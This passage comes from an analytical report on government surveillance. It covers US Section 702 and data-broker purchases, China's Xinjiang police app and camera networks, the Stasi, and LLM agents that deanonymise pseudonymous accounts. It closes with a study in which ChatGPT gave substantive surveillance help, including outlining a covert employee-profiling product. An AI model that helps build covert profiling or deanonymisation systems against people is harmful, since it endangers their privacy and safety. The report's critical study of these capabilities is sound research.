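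| Tempora | GCHQ intercepts cable traffic in bulk | The name, the number of cables and the storage times |

### How Section 702 works

PRISM and Upstream both operate under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which agencies use to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US firms. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but court orders allow collection to continue until March 2027. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the rules and yearly statistics, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). To see how the rules work, suppose a salesman in Ohio sells machine parts to an engineer in Turkey, and the NSA thinks the engineer also supplies a foreign missile programme.

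The process starts with *certification*. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence list the broad categories of intelligence they want. These include weapons proliferation, terrorism, foreign governments and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The surveillance court reviews the categories and the agencies' procedures, but it does not approve individual targets. It refused the first drug-trafficking application in February 2025 because the NSA and CIA procedures did not spell out a strict enough test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

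An NSA analyst can then *target* the engineer by choosing his email address as a selector. The analyst must explain in writing why the user appears to be a foreigner outside the United States and why his messages are likely to contain foreign intelligence. Justice Department staff review the decision afterwards. Nobody has to suspect the engineer of a crime, so an innocent official or scientist who knows something useful can also be a target. ODNI says that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, which is true in the sense that an analyst chooses every account.

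If the engineer uses an American email provider, the government sends the provider his address, and the provider has to hand over his messages, including the salesman's replies. Officials call the collection of those replies *incidental*, though they know it will happen. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* quotes the Board stressing that Americans may be in touch with a target for ordinary business or personal reasons, without either side having done anything wrong. ODNI's figures do not include an estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies hold.

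*Minimisation* rules limit how the agencies may keep, use and share these messages. An intelligence report about the engineer would normally call the salesman "a U.S. person" instead of naming him, but other agencies can ask for his name if they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities in response to such requests in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

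An analyst may later search the stored messages for the salesman's name or phone number. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and FBI staff must also record a reason and get approval. The search doesn't need a warrant in current practice, although one federal district court has held that the Constitution requires one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Critics call these "backdoor searches" because the government could not have targeted the salesman under Section 702. To target him, it would need a court order based on evidence that he was an agent of a foreign power. Such orders covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US persons.

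### What the figures for 2025 count

The number of foreign targets rose by about a fifth in 2025, to nearly 350,000. It has risen every year except 2020 since ODNI began reporting it. The figures for searches about Americans are harder to interpret.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| American search terms for message content: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
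| American search terms: FBI (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone for Americans | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The figure of 7,724 counts the different search terms for Americans used by agencies other than the FBI, though people sometimes quote it as the total number of searches for Americans. If an analyst looks up the same email address 50 times, ODNI counts it once. One person may also account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two phone numbers. The FBI's own count can be inflated because it can run many searches in a batch, and if one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, it counts all 50.

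In 2025 the FBI could search data on only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets, or roughly 10,600. Its reported searches have also fallen sharply, from as many as 3.4 million in 2021. The fall is partly real, because agents now have to choose to include Section 702 data when they search, and partly a result of counting each distinct search term once instead of counting every search.

Critics also object that some searches were never counted. Just Security describes an FBI "advanced filter function" that listed everyone in contact with a chosen foreign target. An agent could open the engineer's messages, select the salesman from the list and read only their correspondence. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not record a reason or count it. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, and the FBI disabled it in early 2025. The overseers told the surveillance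 court that they lacked the historical data to check how agents had used it.

According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI has since used a second, similar tool, and the NSA and CIA have tools like it. If so, every agency's count for 2025 is incomplete. This allegation is less certain than the first because the surveillance court described the earlier tool in an opinion the government has released, while the claim about the newer tools comes from press reports of a secret March 2026 opinion. The American Prospect (2026) credits The New York Times with revealing that opinion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in November for its release.

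Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that more than 99 per cent of his agency's searches follow the rules. His figure and the critics' allegation could both be accurate, because auditors can check only the searches that agencies record, and the pass rate excludes any they leave unrecorded.

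### How agencies buy data

Section 702 requires paperwork for every target, but an agency can buy data on millions of people under a single contract. Suppose a person opens a free weather app. The app uses an online auction to fill an advertising space, which sends out the phone's advertising identifier and often its location. Many companies, including the losing bidders, receive this data, and some keep it. Brokers combine it with data from other apps and sell access to contractors, who give government agencies a searchable map. An official can draw a shape around a building, see which phones were there, and follow one of them to where it is kept overnight. The identifier does not contain a name, but the official can often find one from the home address.

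Several agencies have acknowledged such purchases, usually after a senator or an inspector general pressed them.

| Agency | What it bought | How this became public |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Records of internet traffic, including Americans' | Letter from its director to Senator Ron Wyden, published in 2024 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone locations worldwide, including in the United States | Memo to Wyden's office, 2021 |
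| FBI | Phone locations from advertising data, for a past project | Its director's testimony to the Senate, 2023 |
| Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Secret Service | Phone locations | Inspector general's report, 2023 |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Phone locations, in 2017 and 2018 | Its answers to Congress and the press, 2020 |

The list is almost certainly incomplete, and politicians who oversee the agencies disagree about the basic facts. The campaign group Demand Progress accuses Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, of falsely denying that intelligence agencies buy Americans' data from brokers. The statements from the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency show that both have done so.

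The Defense Intelligence Agency said it kept Americans' location data in a separate database and had searched it five times in two and a half years. The number is small, but the agency had already collected the records, and a later director could authorise more searches. More than two dozen advocacy groups want Congress to close this "data broker loophole", according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They argue that the government should not be able to buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

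### Joining federal databases together

The US government also holds a great deal of data that people had to provide to pay taxes or receive benefits. Agencies have traditionally kept these files apart, partly because of privacy laws. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and with officials he designated.

The Department of Homeland Security then connected its system for checking immigration status to Social Security records, so that election officials could check the citizenship of many voters at once. The agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also gave the department personal data on millions of patients. In August 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that staff of Trump's Department of Government Efficiency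 had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security oversight. The administration replied that the data was secure.

Immigration officials also asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only about 47,000 of them, or fewer than 4 per cent, which shows that two agencies can each hold large databases and still fail to connect most of the people in them. In a court filing in February 2026, an IRS official admitted that the agency had wrongly given out addresses in some of the matched cases.

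Public evidence shows links between particular databases, but not a single file on every resident. Palantir, which supplies data software to several of the agencies, denies building such a file. A government would not necessarily need one, because a Social Security number lets officials join separate records about the same person whenever they want to. Outsiders can't easily see how often officials do this, because no agency publishes an annual count of such matches comparable to ODNI's figures for Section 702.

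### What the collection achieved

The phone-metadata programme has the clearest record, and it is poor. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), which drew on classified files, concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect. He had sent money to a Somali terrorist group but had not planned an attack, and the FBI might have found him without them.

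A separate review group that President Barack Obama appointed had reached a similar conclusion in December 2013. It said investigators could have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary orders for particular phone numbers. Such orders are targeted, so the finding counts against collecting everyone's records but not against using phone records as evidence.

In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with one that left the records with phone companies and let the NSA request those of a suspect and the suspect's direct contacts. The Board found in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years, and that only two of the resulting intelligence reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of the two led to a new investigation.

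Section 702 has a much better record. The Board judged it a strong and effective tool against terrorism in July 2014, according to E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*. In about 30 of the cases the Board reviewed, Section 702 surveillance first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 others it helped an existing investigation. Most of these cases were outside the United States, but in 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him urgently for advice on making explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway.

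The Zazi case is good evidence for watching the accounts of people already linked to terrorism. It also shows why incidental collection can be useful, since the important message came from someone inside the United States. It is weaker evidence for Section 702 specifically, because an investigator who knew the courier's address might have obtained an individual order to monitor it.

The Board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023 and still considered it highly valuable. But its majority distinguished the value of collecting foreigners' messages from the value of searching them for information about Americans. The FBI had made nearly five million such searches between 2019 and 2022, and the majority found the government had offered little to justify them. Two of the five members thought the majority had undervalued the searches.

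Officials often cite more impressive figures. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* credits Section 702 with more than half of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia, Iran and China. These percentages show that analysts use the material heavily, but not how much of it the agencies could have learned in another way or whether it changed any decision. They also concern foreign intelligence in general, whereas the Board's case studies concern terrorism.

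The lapse in the law has not yet tested how the United States would do without this collection, because court orders still compel companies to supply data. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

British officials rate bulk phone records more highly than the American Board did, possibly because British agencies use them differently. MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk phone data in 2015, compared with the NSA's 300 or so seeds in 2012. Frequent use suggests that investigators find the records convenient, but does not prove that they needed to hold everyone's.

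There is much less evidence on purchased data. The IRS tried to use phone locations to find criminal suspects and gave up because it had not located any. That one trial reveals little about what the military or border agencies gain from much larger purchases.

### Whether collection is still the scarce step

The United States and Britain are no longer limited by their ability to collect phone contacts and locations. The NSA had nearly complete records from the companies in its programme, yet it found almost nothing in them that other methods would have missed. GCHQ's staff could read only a tiny fraction of what the agency intercepted. If each of the 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 sent or received 50 messages a day, reading them all at one minute per message would take more than 36,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Nobody has time to read everything, so any search for the salesman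 in Ohio starts from a specific name.

Governments can also find it harder to link records than to collect them. The IRS matched fewer than 4 per cent of the people on the immigration list. More data would not necessarily have helped, because the officials lacked a reliable way to tell whether records in different files belonged to the same person.

The content of private conversations is harder to obtain. Section 702 covers messages to and from targeted foreigners, which leaves out most of what Americans say to one another. Providers often have no readable messages to hand over when those messages are end-to-end encrypted, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. Companies can also stop holding data centrally, as Google did with Location History. A government that reads everyone's communications, which Amodei fears, would therefore still need to collect more messages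 as well as analyze them faster. But a government that only wants to know who met whom may already have the data.

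## What China is known to collect and how it uses it

The Chinese government publishes nothing comparable to the American counts of foreign targets and searches. Its police ministry answers only to the Communist Party and need not report its surveillance to any other agency. Outsiders rely on purchase notices, local yearbooks, officials' announcements and a copy of one police app. These sources show what the authorities bought or told officers to do more clearly than they show how well these measures worked.

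### A police app from Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. The government began detaining them en masse in late 2016, and by 2019 it was holding up to a million in "political education" camps, according to credible estimates. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which merges data on residents and flags people as risky. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the phone app officers use to receive the platform's instructions and send back information.

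Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers examined a version from November 2017. Because they had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, they could see many of the forms and menus that officers used, but not the calculations on the central computers.

The platform collects data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also receives records from checkpoints, entrance gates at housing compounds and, apparently, parcel deliveries, and it tracks people's electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials enter much of the rest by hand, including a person's blood type, political affiliation and height to the centimetre. Since 2014 the region has sent 200,000 officials from government offices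 and state companies to visit households regularly, and a later campaign requires officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. The platform links this information to each person's national identity number, which serves the same purpose as the surnames in Scott's account.

The app lists 36 types of people for officers to give special attention and 51 internet tools for them to treat as suspicious. Most of what it lists has no obvious connection with violence.

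| Area of life | Examples of what the app treats as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Religion | Going on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, or collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Travel | Returning from abroad, moving house, or coming home suddenly after a long absence |
| Phones | Giving up a smartphone, using one registered to someone else, or having WhatsApp |
| Home | Using an abnormal amount of electricity, or seldom using the front door |
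| Relationships | Having links to someone abroad, on the run or already on a watch list |

If a woman drives her brother's car, the platform can detect that she is not the registered owner and send an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer finds her, questions her, and fills in a form that can include her bank account, the internet tools she uses, and her relatives' names and identity numbers. He then records whether she seems suspicious and needs further investigation. The app also scores officers on the tasks they complete, which gives him a reason to carry out the mission.

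The rule behind this mission is simply that officers investigate whenever a vehicle's driver is not its owner. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to work this way, but could not tell whether the central system used more advanced methods. The best-documented case of "AI surveillance" may therefore have involved little AI. Even with simple rules, officials can face the trade-off between false alarms and missed targets that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, because each rule they add sends officers after more people.

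Some of the people the platform flags are sent to camps. The authorities use it to generate lists of people, whom officials then assess for detention. Officials were instructed that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones came with it in the foreign country where he lived, and the police asked for a receipt. She sent one, but shortly afterwards they took him to a camp.

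An official had to approve each detention, but this gave people little protection. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow it without question. Nobody outside the government knows what share of detainees the platform selected. A million detainees would be about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims, far too many for a list of likely terrorists. A government that wants to control a whole population may accept a system that flags many harmless people, and Human Rights Watch concluded that finding real terrorists was not a central aim of this one.

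Keeping up with the system also took a great deal of work, and one official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red from it. The system did not seem to be connected to similar ones elsewhere in China. Officers investigating someone who had disappeared from the data could select "has left Xinjiang" from a menu, but a connected system would already have had that information.

### Identity numbers, cameras and city platforms

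Police elsewhere in China use similar systems less intrusively. For decades the Party kept track of people through their workplaces, registered home addresses and secret personal files. This became harder after 1979, when economic reform let millions of people move around the country for work. Around 2000 the police ministry began the Golden Shield Project to connect its separate databases. People must show their national identity card to use many public and private services, and this *real-name registration* gives the databases a common identifier for each person. Chinese police should therefore find it much easier to link records than American officials did when they compared immigration and tax files.

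The Skynet programme expanded the camera network in cities, and Sharp Eyes, which started around 2016, expanded it in the countryside. The often-repeated claim that China has more than 600 million cameras comes from the market research company IHS Markit, which estimated 176 million in 2016 and forecast 626 million by 2020. Human Rights Watch took both figures from a Chinese news article of November 2017.

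The larger number is thus a prediction, not a count. China would have had to add more than 300,000 cameras every day for four years to reach it. The estimate for 2016, about one camera for every eight people, is more plausible, but it includes cameras in private spaces. Police may be able to obtain a shop's recordings after a crime but not watch its cameras live.

The number of cameras connected to a surveillance system does not show how many video feeds the police can use. In Shanghai's Pudong district, a control centre called the "City Brain" tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish disposal. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, while a Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that it shared over 8,000 video channels with the police. The figures come from different years and may not count the same thing, and the police also have their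 own cameras.

In a 2023 purchase document, Zhangjiang, a town within Pudong, asked for software that would detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Baidu, the Chinese search company, won the contract. Ryan and colleagues could not establish from Chinese sources exactly how the system operates, and it may be less capable than what the town requested.

Any available results tend to come from the police. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive in the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The story is believable, because even sceptics think AI is good at matching a face to a known suspect. But one selected success does not show how many fugitives the cameras missed or how many people officers stopped by mistake.

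### Social credit

China has no single national "social credit score" for every citizen. The term covers several schemes that outsiders often treat as one. Many accounts of Chinese surveillance nonetheless include such a score. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), for example, describes the system as collecting large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring".

The national social credit system consists mainly of records and blacklists, many of them about companies, that show who has broken particular laws or failed to meet obligations. The best-known list names people who have disobeyed a court judgment, often by not paying a debt, and it can stop them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried points systems. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started its residents at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. Sesame Credit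 also scores individuals, but it is a commercial product from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

Such records can still affect people outside the scheme that produced them. Shanghai prosecutors use software called the 206 System to help decide whether to detain a suspect before trial. Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, found that it considered more than 50 factors, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. A person's finances can therefore affect whether he is jailed before trial, even if he has no overall citizen score.

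### Pei's count of the people involved

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that the system's strength comes mainly from labour and organisation, and that the attention to cameras has obscured this. He based his estimates on the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 counties and districts publish, which sometimes include the number of informants the police recruited or of people they were watching. He gives the main results in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) and explains the figure for the secret police in the article *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024).

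| Group | Pei's estimate | How he made it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic secret police | 60,000–100,000 | Assumes 3–5 per cent of about two million police |
| General informants | 9.8–15.4 million | Applies shares of 0.7–1.1 per cent from local yearbooks to the whole population |
| People on two main watch lists | 7.3–12.7 million | Extends figures from local yearbooks to the whole country |

The secret police estimate works out to one officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one full-time employee for every 165 people in 1989. At that ratio, China would have about 8.5 million. Pei's assumption about the secret police's share of all police rests on few local figures, such as 2.4 per cent in the city of Puyang in 1993 and 5.7 per cent in a district of Xinjiang's capital in 2012. But even if the share were 5.7 per cent nationwide, China would have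 only 114,000 secret police officers, still far fewer relative to its population than East Germany had.

China can manage with so few secret police because other people do most of the watching. The secret police investigate important cases and direct ordinary police stations to keep track of everyone else on the lists. Neighbourhood committees, universities and state companies help. Pei says in China Books Review (2024) that a huge number of people do this work, but not many of them are on the security payroll. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. They could do this for only a few targets, since watching even 7.3 million people this way would take more than 36 million watchers.

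Informants hear things that cameras would miss. In 2008 the police in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, learned from informants that teachers at a middle school were using the internet to try to organise a strike. In Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*, Pei says the police particularly like to recruit taxi drivers, security guards and cleaners, who see many people in their work. He also warns there that the 15 million informants exist "on paper" and that their productivity is hard to judge. One urban district in the north-east reported recruiting about 800 agents and contacts for its secret police in 2005, yet the secret police of an average city collect only several hundred useful pieces of information a year, so many informants may report almost nothing.

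Local officials write the yearbooks to record their accomplishments, so they have a reason to inflate recruitment figures, and the places that disclose numbers may not be typical. Pei's totals are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Pei's claim that labour matters more than technology is harder to test. He points out that people can evade devices by wrapping a phone in foil or turning up the television, and that officials and informants still have to check where listed people are. But he also says that the technical details are highly classified and that most research on them shows only what hardware the government bought. If so, no outsider, including Pei, can measure how much the technology contributes.

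The evidence from Xinjiang partly supports Pei, because the most automated surveillance in China also needed an unusually large number of people. The region's 200,000 visiting officials amount to one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, a higher ratio than the Stasi's, although these officials had other jobs and did not all watch people full-time. Pei thinks the system in the rest of the country works well while the authorities are watching slightly under 1 per cent of the population, but could become overwhelmed if an economic slump turned another 1 per cent into protesters or troublemakers.

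### Language models in police stations and courts

Many Chinese authorities announced in 2025 that they had started using large language models, often ones made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run. Ryan and colleagues collected such announcements, along with purchase documents and job advertisements.

| Authority | What it says the software does |
|---|---|
| City of Hangzhou | Helps its City Brain process data |
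| Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu | Analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers |
| Prison administration of Fujian province | Links prisoners' communications, family background and risk reports, to predict how they will behave |
| Prosecutors in Anhui province | Reviews theft, injury and driving cases, cutting the time prosecutors need by 50–70 per cent |

Only the last entry gives a result, and it measures speed, not accuracy. A prosecutor could save half his time by accepting recommendations without reading the file, even if they were wrong. Ryan and colleagues say the use of such models in city platforms is in "relatively early stages". An announcement also takes a local government little effort, at a time when Beijing is urging every part of the state to adopt AI.

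The technology can change how people make decisions even if it is not especially accurate. In March 2025, Shanghai prosecutors added DeepSeek to a case-handling system that recommends charges and sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison has to explain why and complete an approval form, while agreeing with the model takes no extra work. Defence lawyers cannot easily challenge the result, because prosecutors using the 206 System do not tell them how accurate it is or what data it relies on.

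### Automated censorship

The evidence that AI works is better for censorship, because platforms use it every day on enormous numbers of posts. In Baidu's system, models estimate the probability that a post breaks the rules. The software can then block the post, limit its spread or queue it for human review, and the reviewers' decisions help improve the models. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell such tools to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own users. This gives China's largest technology companies a commercial reason to make censorship cheaper.

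Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work of censorship. They also read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what is politically sensitive. The advertisements do not show how many posts each person checks or how often the software is wrong. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the models improve.

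Their most direct test was to show Chinese chatbots 200 politically sensitive images to see what the models would refuse to discuss. They found that censorship applied to pictures as well as text. The test shows that the models can withhold answers, but it provides little evidence about how well police could use them to find a dissident.

China's surveillance is still weaker in minority languages because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for close monitoring. Companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the government is paying for models that can process text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. It has begun testing some of these models.

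### Surveillance systems sold abroad

China also sells surveillance technology to other governments and to companies. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,636 international deals involving facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They started with a list of reports on such sales, then used software to search companies' websites and news coverage, and had people check each deal the software found. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

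Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 surveillance AI deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones. Richer countries buy more technology of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with exports of other advanced products such as robots. After that adjustment, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no clear tilt toward either group.

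Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that unrest prompts rulers to buy. The purchases coincided with less fair elections, but Beraja and colleagues see both as parts of a wider effort to consolidate control, so the cameras may not have made the elections less fair.

The dataset records announced deals, some of which may have had little to do with repression, such as a German company's sale of security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Prices are known for only about 5 per cent of deals, and the data do not show whether a buyer installed the system, kept it running or caught anyone with it. American companies may also publicise fewer of their sales to autocracies, although China's exports still stood out when Beraja and colleagues excluded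 American sales.

Pei expects foreign buyers to get less from the equipment than China does. China also relies on party members in villages, factories and universities to recruit millions of mostly unpaid informants, and a government cannot import that network along with the cameras and software. Buyers would still learn more about what people do in public, which could be enough to identify the leaders of a demonstration.

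## Whether AI removes the shortage of human analysts

East Germany's Stasi is the usual benchmark for how much labour it takes to watch a whole population. By the end of the 1980s it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the German agency that took over its files. About one in 180 of East Germany's 16.4 million people worked for the Stasi full-time, close to Pei's figure of one in 165. Including informers, the ratio was about one in 59. The Soviet KGB had one employee for every 595 citizens, according to *The Lives of Others*, an account of the Stasi's archive (Jedlitschka 2012).

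Few governments could afford a secret police that large. If AI can do the same work, close surveillance becomes much cheaper, and a ruler depends on fewer people who might refuse to take part.

### What the Stasi's staff did

The Stasi's headcount overstates how many people AI could have replaced, because many of its employees were not analysts. Some guarded politicians, inspected passports, traded in weapons or investigated crimes. Others searched the mail or secretly broke into homes.

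The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Their files ranged from a few pages on a routine security check to more than a hundred volumes. The Stasi Records Archive now holds about 111 kilometres of documents. Its file cards take up about 12 kilometres and came from some 5,700 indexes.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of this went unread. A rough calculation suggests the reading itself was manageable. If a metre of shelf holds 8,000 sheets and each sheet takes a minute to read, about 8,200 people could read all the surviving documents in a year. That is fewer than one in ten of the Stasi's full-time staff, and the documents had built up over 40 years. It would have been harder to notice that a sheet in one office concerned the same person or plan as a sheet in another.

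Historians disagree about how well the Stasi handled its information. Jedlitschka thinks its information system worked extremely well to the end, and blames the collapse of 1989 on leaders who did not act on its reports. Booß (2021), in *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the Failure of the Cybernetic Utopia"), argues that the system was often overloaded long before then. Some officers hoped to steer the whole state with well-organised information, but travel between East and West grew in the 1970s, and the Stasi wanted to check more and more people. Booß adds that more information can make the important parts harder to find. Both historians could be partly right, because staff can quickly look up a named person in an archive that also contains warnings nobody looks for.

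National Geographic's *As Germany's secret-police archive shutters, reckoning for its victims continues* describes an East German man named Wittenburg, who found a report on his English-language letters in his Stasi file. The Stasi had noted that it could not evaluate the letters because of the language. A language model could have translated them in seconds. But the file also contained reports from his boss, a union colleague and the partner of his wife's best friend. A model could have replaced those informers only if the conversations they reported had left a written or recorded trace.

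### Putting names to anonymous accounts

The best measurement of AI doing an investigator's work comes from experiments on *deanonymisation*, or finding the real person behind a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were.

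A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile of jobs, places and interests. The researchers had names, usernames and direct links removed from the profile, then gave it to an AI agent that could search the web and choose what to look up next. The agent could name someone or decline to guess. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 per cent of its guesses were right.

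Each profile cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 for every correct identification. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. If an investigator needed four hours at $30 an hour, each profile would cost $120, at least 30 times as much. The four hours and the $30 wage are illustrative, since the researchers did not set human investigators the same task.

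In a separate test, the software had to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Comparing every profile with every account would have taken about 88 million comparisons, so the researchers narrowed the search in stages. They first turned each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and kept the 100 nearest accounts. A cheap model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none. A more expensive model then checked that pair and gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded guesses with low scores.

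With the cut-off set so that 99 per cent of the guesses were right, the software found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method, based on a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 per cent. It compared people on 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, and could not use a remark that fell outside that list. The embedding search alone found 4.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having language models weigh the evidence about a few candidates, the part most like an analyst's work.

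### Why dissidents would be harder to identify

People who link to their own LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous, and they probably mention their jobs and cities more freely than someone with a reason to hide. The researchers removed the most obvious clues but kept others, such as employers and universities. They say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Their other tests gave weaker results.

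| Task | Correctly matched | Share of guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Search the web for two smaller groups of Reddit users | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| Search the web for 33 scientists from redacted interviews | 27% | 82% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users' posts across different film forums | 2.8% | 99% |

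The interviews are the most realistic case, because Anthropic had partly redacted them to protect the scientists' privacy before publishing them, and the researchers were not given the answers. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists, apparently named two wrongly, and refused or declined to guess for the rest. But scientists are unusually easy to find, because they publish papers about the projects they describe. The researchers also had to judge for themselves whether each match was right.

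On the film forums, users who revealed more were easier to match. At 90 per cent precision, the software matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A dissident who posts one leaflet and closes the account is therefore much harder to identify this way than one who argues online for years.

The matching tests were also easier because everyone in them had an account to find. If police search for the secret accounts of 10,000 civil servants, only a handful may have one, and the police could wrongly accuse any of the others. Lermen and colleagues examined this problem using Reddit histories that they had split in two. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software could find about 9 per cent of the matches with 90 per cent of its guesses correct.

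That estimate is much less certain than the others. It holds only if the software guesses wrongly for no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. A test of that size cannot distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in 10,000, and at the higher rate fewer than one guess in ten would be right.

A government would have some advantages over the researchers, who used only public text. It could obtain connection records from an internet provider or compare an account's active hours with a suspect's movements. Where people must register online accounts under their real names, as in China, police often don't need to infer who owns an account. Reading clues in text matters more when the platform is abroad and won't cooperate. A government could also afford to try to identify every user, since running the agent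 once on 100 million profiles at the same price per profile would cost $100 million to $400 million.

### A chatbot as surveillance engineer

A government also needs people to design and program its surveillance systems, and AI can do some of their work. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026, using the public website without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33.

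ChatGPT answered most often when a request looked like ordinary engineering. It answered six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, which included facial recognition across hundreds of cameras, but only two of the seven about systems that would monitor people and act with little human review, and four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship. One answer outlined a product that would secretly profile employees and estimate, among other things, how likely each was to file a formal complaint. In another, ChatGPT explained how to classify people's politics from their writing but declined to supply a working program.

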